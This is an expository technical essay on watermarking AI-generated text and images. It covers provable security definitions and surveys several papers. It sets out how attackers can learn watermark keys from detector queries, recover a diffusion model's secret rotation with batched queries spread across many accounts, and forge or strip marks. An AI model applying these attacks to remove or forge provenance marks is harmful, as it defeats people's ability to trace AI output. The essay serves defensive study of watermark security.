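Anyone who can query a detector can check whether a forgery passes, and can also use the answers to learn about the key. According to *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Google already lets the public use its SynthID detector and has announced a version that programs can query. Anthropic has announced one for its text watermark. (Calculations without a named source are worked here.)

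### What one answer reveals

In a red-green watermark with a four-token context and half the vocabulary green, a 200-token text needs 129 green tokens to exceed the threshold of $z = 4$. If an attacker adds a token to a 199-token passage with 128 green tokens, the detector flags the result only if the new token is green. One query therefore reveals that token's colour with certainty, and the attacker can write any context they like. An attacker who only sees outputs needs about 50 occurrences of a context to judge a likely token's colour, and a four-token context may never recur.

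An exact score reveals more than a yes-or-no answer, because the attacker's text no longer has to be near the detection threshold. In any 200-token text, changing the last token from red to green raises $z$ by 0.14. If the attacker wrote the text without the key, its score carries about 4.9 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer.

An attacker who gets $q$ yes-or-no answers from the detector learns at most $q$ bits about the key, because there are only $2^q$ possible sequences of answers. This holds even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The answers therefore raise the chance of finding the seed by a factor of at most $2^q$.

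After 128 queries, this bound no longer guarantees any secrecy for a 128-bit seed, and a public detector may answer millions of queries. The bound doesn't guarantee that the marking rule stays secret either. If a scheme uses one fixed green list for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the answers to 50,000 well-chosen queries could reveal the whole list.

An attacker learns only from answers they can't predict, so many answers carry far less than one bit. If an attacker submits ordinary human writing to a detector with a false-positive rate of one in a million, nearly every answer is "no", and collecting 128 bits takes about six million queries. An attacker who predicts every answer learns nothing, and one who sends a million queries and mispredicts at most three answers learns at most about 57 bits.

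Undetectability doesn't make the detector's answers predictable, because its definition gives the attacker the model's responses but not access to the detector. Suppose a detector must accept marked strings of 16,384 bits with up to 20% of their bits changed and must reject unrelated strings, but may do anything in between. Its designer could make it return the first bit of the seed when exactly 3,301 bits differ from the marked string, the second when 3,302 differ, and so on. The model's responses would be as undetectable as before, but 128 queries to the detector would reveal the seed.

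### Ideal pseudorandom codes

Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, define a pseudorandom code (PRC) that rules this out. Their attacker can request codewords for chosen messages and submit strings for decoding, in any order. One of two systems answers:

- The real system uses the code's algorithms and a secret key.
- The ideal system has no key. It answers each request for a codeword with a fresh random string, which it stores with the message. When the attacker submits a string for decoding, it looks for a stored string that differs in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the positions. It returns the message stored with that string, or reports that there is none.

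The code is ideal if every efficient attacker $A$ has only a negligible chance of telling the two apart:

$$\left|\Pr[A^{\text{real}} \to 1] - \Pr[A^{\text{ideal}} \to 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

An attacker can predict the ideal system's answers by comparing each submitted string with the codewords received so far, so the real system's answers must be just as predictable. The two-run argument used earlier for undetectable watermarks also applies to this attacker, because two separate runs against the ideal system are almost independent. So no efficient attacker can guess a pre-chosen property of the key noticeably better than chance.

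The construction starts from an ordinary PRC and gives it an exact limit:

1. The generator draws a random string $r$ and applies a PRF to $r$ and the message $m$. It splits the result into a tag $R_1$ and a second string $R_2$.
2. It encodes $r$, $m$ and $R_1$ with the ordinary PRC, using $R_2$ wherever the PRC would normally draw random bits.
3. The decoder recovers $r$, $m$ and the tag, and checks the tag with the PRF. An attacker who invents a new $r$ and $m$ has a $2^{-128}$ chance of guessing a 128-bit tag.
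4. The decoder now knows everything that went into the codeword, so it can compute the original again and count the differences. It accepts only if they number at most $\delta n$.

With 16,384 bits and $\delta = 20\%$, the decoder accepts up to 3,276 changed bits and rejects 3,277 or more, so there is no range in between where its answers could depend on the key in some other way.

This works only if the ordinary PRC can still recover $r$ and $m$ when the attacker picks the changes after seeing many codewords. Alrabiah and colleagues prove this for a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code. The public key is consistent with far more parity checks than the operator uses, and the attacker can't tell which ones the operator picked. Detection therefore works as if the operator had picked them at random after the attacker made the changes. A string with few enough changes satisfies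 clearly more than half of all the consistent checks, so a random selection of them will almost certainly detect it. Someone who knew the operator's checks could defeat the detector with far fewer changes, so robustness also depends on keeping those checks secret.

The result assumes that learning parity with noise is hard even for attackers whose running time grows like $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$. The code tolerates changes to just under a quarter of the bits. No code that carries a message can do better. Random codewords for 0 and 1 agree in about half their positions, so an attacker can write a string that differs from each in about a quarter of its positions.

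The code would also be too long for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has room for only 16,384 bits. To carry a message of more than one bit, the construction gives each bit of a random string its own codeword. With a 128-bit string and 16,384-bit codewords, that takes over two million bits, not counting the message itself.

In a second version, the attacker has the public encoding key and can also query the decoder. This version replaces the PRF with a public hash function, which the proof treats as a random function. The attacker must first hash $r$ and $m$ to write a valid codeword, so it already knows what the decoder will return. This version tolerates changes to at most one bit in 32.

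### Queries sent in one batch

Anyone who has a copy of the model and an image with the PRC watermark can estimate the signs of the image's starting numbers, and so knows what to change to remove the mark. An earlier defence hid this information by applying the same secret rotation to the starting numbers of every image. Its proof covered attackers who collect marked images but can't query the detector.

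*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* considers an attacker who can also submit one large batch of queries, all chosen in advance. The attacker can divide the batch among many accounts to get around per-account limits. The paper reports that about $d^2$ answers, or 268 million for Stable Diffusion 2.1, are enough to approximate the secret rotation of $d$ starting numbers. A thousand accounts each sending one query per second would need about three days.

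In the paper's tests at this size, the recovered directions had an average similarity of 0.87 to 0.99 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.008. The 0.99 result is too accurate for the stated number of queries, because recovering a truly random rotation that closely would take at least 1.3 bits per answer, and a yes or no carries at most one. The attack probably needed more queries than reported for the 0.99 result, though the lower results are within the limit. If the operator computes the rotation from a 128-bit seed, the attacker gets a usable copy of the rotation without learning the seed.

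The paper's own scheme adds a one-time rotation for each image. The first half of the codeword carries a random number, from which the detector reconstructs this rotation. The detector then uses the rotation to read the second half and compares it with the output of a pseudorandom function. The first half depends only on the long-term rotation and tolerates more errors than the second, so noise strong enough to spoil the first half will almost always have spoiled the second already. The detector's answers therefore depend almost entirely on the one-time rotation, which no other image shares. With 16,384 starting numbers, the two halves' error limits must differ by at least 3.7 percentage points.

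To state the theorem, let $S(A, \varepsilon)$ be the probability that attacker $A$ removes the mark by moving the starting numbers a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and let $W$ be an attacker who simply adds random noise. For every efficient $A$ with batched access,

$$S(A, \varepsilon) - S(W, \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon) \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ allows for an attacker who learns which directions belong to each half and puts the whole change into one half. The paper first proves the bound with truly random components and then replaces them with pseudorandom ones.

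Generating an image with Stable Diffusion 2.1 takes 2.5 seconds. The scheme adds 0.1 seconds to this and 0.2 seconds to checking an image. It uses about 25% more memory than the earlier defence. Image quality stayed about the same, and the detector recognised 93% of images after JPEG compression at quality 50.

In the definition, the attacker receives the target image only after the detector has answered the batch, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who queries the detector about the image they want to alter. It also doesn't cover attackers who adapt their queries to earlier answers. According to the paper, such an attacker could probably learn the long-term rotation too, with a number of queries that again grows like $d^2$.

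### Publishing the detector

If an operator keeps the detector private, everyone else has to trust the operator. A hospital may not want to send it a patient's records for checking, and a court may not want to rely on a company's own test of whether its model wrote a harmful text. With a red-green watermark, publishing the key would solve both problems but would also let anyone forge the watermark.

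Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, use a digital signature instead. The operator signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public one. By definition, no efficient attacker can sign a new message, even with the public key and many signatures on messages of their choice. The generator hides a signature in the text:

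1. It writes $\ell$ tokens in the ordinary way, hashes them and signs the hash.
2. It adds error correction to the signature and masks the result with a second hash of the same tokens, so that the bits look random.
3. It writes the next $\ell$ tokens and hashes them to a single bit. If this isn't the first bit of the masked signature, it discards those tokens and tries again, which takes two attempts on average.
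4. It does the same for each remaining bit.

When there is little choice of wording, as after "Tyrannosaurus", the generator may never find the right bit. It then accepts a wrong one, and error correction repairs it later.

The detector tries every starting point, reads out the signature and checks it with the public key. Readers can therefore extract a complete signature from each marked passage, but this doesn't help them find the signing key. The protection is only computational, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could work out the signing key from the public key alone.

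The mark needs a long passage of text, 6,160 tokens before error correction with $\ell = 16$ and a 384-bit signature. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection only if twice that many consecutive tokens survive unchanged. They call the scheme distortion-free only for readers without the public key, because anyone with the key can run the detector.

They prove that any text the detector accepts must share at least $\ell$ consecutive tokens with genuine output. This doesn't support their conclusion that a forgery must consist overwhelmingly of genuine tokens, because the signature covers only the first 16 tokens of a passage. Someone with the public key can read the signature and choose different wording for the rest that carries the same bits, so a forgery of 6,160 tokens might copy only 16. A larger $\ell$ would force the forger to copy more, but it would lengthen every passage in proportion.

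### Signatures that tolerate edits

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, ask for more. Their attacker can collect responses and either holds the public key or can query the detector. For any text the attacker then produces, except with negligible probability,

$$\text{the detector accepts it} \iff \text{it is close to a response the attacker received.}$$

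A watermark is robust if every text close to one the model wrote passes the detector, and unforgeable if only such texts pass. Robustness conflicts with the strictest kind of unforgeability, so Lin and colleagues count a text as forged only if it is far from everything the model wrote.

An ordinary signature fails when a single bit of the message changes, so the generator signs a property-preserving hash, a short summary from which anyone can work out whether two texts are close. The generator divides its response into blocks of equal length. It hashes each block, signs the hash, and hides the hash and signature in the next block. The detector recovers them, checks the signature, and compares the recovered hash with the hash of the preceding block.

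The signature scheme prevents a forger from inventing a signature, and the hash exposes an old signature attached to a very different block. Copying 16 tokens is no longer enough to forge a watermark, because every block except the last must resemble a genuine one. The guarantee doesn't cover the last block's wording, because no later block carries a signature for it.

The scheme has other limits:

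- It tolerates substituted words but not inserted or deleted ones, which shift everything after them into the wrong block. An excerpt that begins in the middle of a block may fail for the same reason.
- The text needs high entropy, because each block must carry a hash and signature whose size is a constant fraction of the block's length.
- The version with a secret detection key uses an ideal PRC and tolerates changes to a constant fraction of each block. The version with a public key builds on the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues, and the fraction it tolerates shrinks towards zero as blocks get longer.

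The hash can also let the detector recover the original wording of an edited text. A teacher could see what the model wrote before a student changed it. In the public-key version, anyone could do this, which may be a problem if the edit was meant to hide something. For example, if a doctor replaced a patient's name in a watermarked letter, a reader with the public key might be able to recover the name.

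### Genuine text, misused

Under this definition, someone can still change "safe" to "unsafe" in a long answer about a medicine and keep the watermark. A reader could find the change by recovering the original, but only if they thought to check.

*Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2025) describes a way to misuse a model's output without editing it. Suppose a model answers a question about steak by advising the user to sear it in a hot pan, and someone publishes the answer as the model's reply to a question about a dead pet. The text is genuine, so none of the detectors above would flag it.

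Bai proposes a watermark that carries a hash of the prompt, followed by hashes of the text written so far. After a few edits, the detector should still find the mark and read the hashes, but they no longer match the text. Similarly, a false prompt doesn't match the prompt hash. To check the prompt, however, the detector needs its exact wording, and the answer must be long enough to carry the hash. At one bit of entropy per token, a 256-bit hash takes at least 256 tokens, so the one-sentence advice about steak is too short to carry it.
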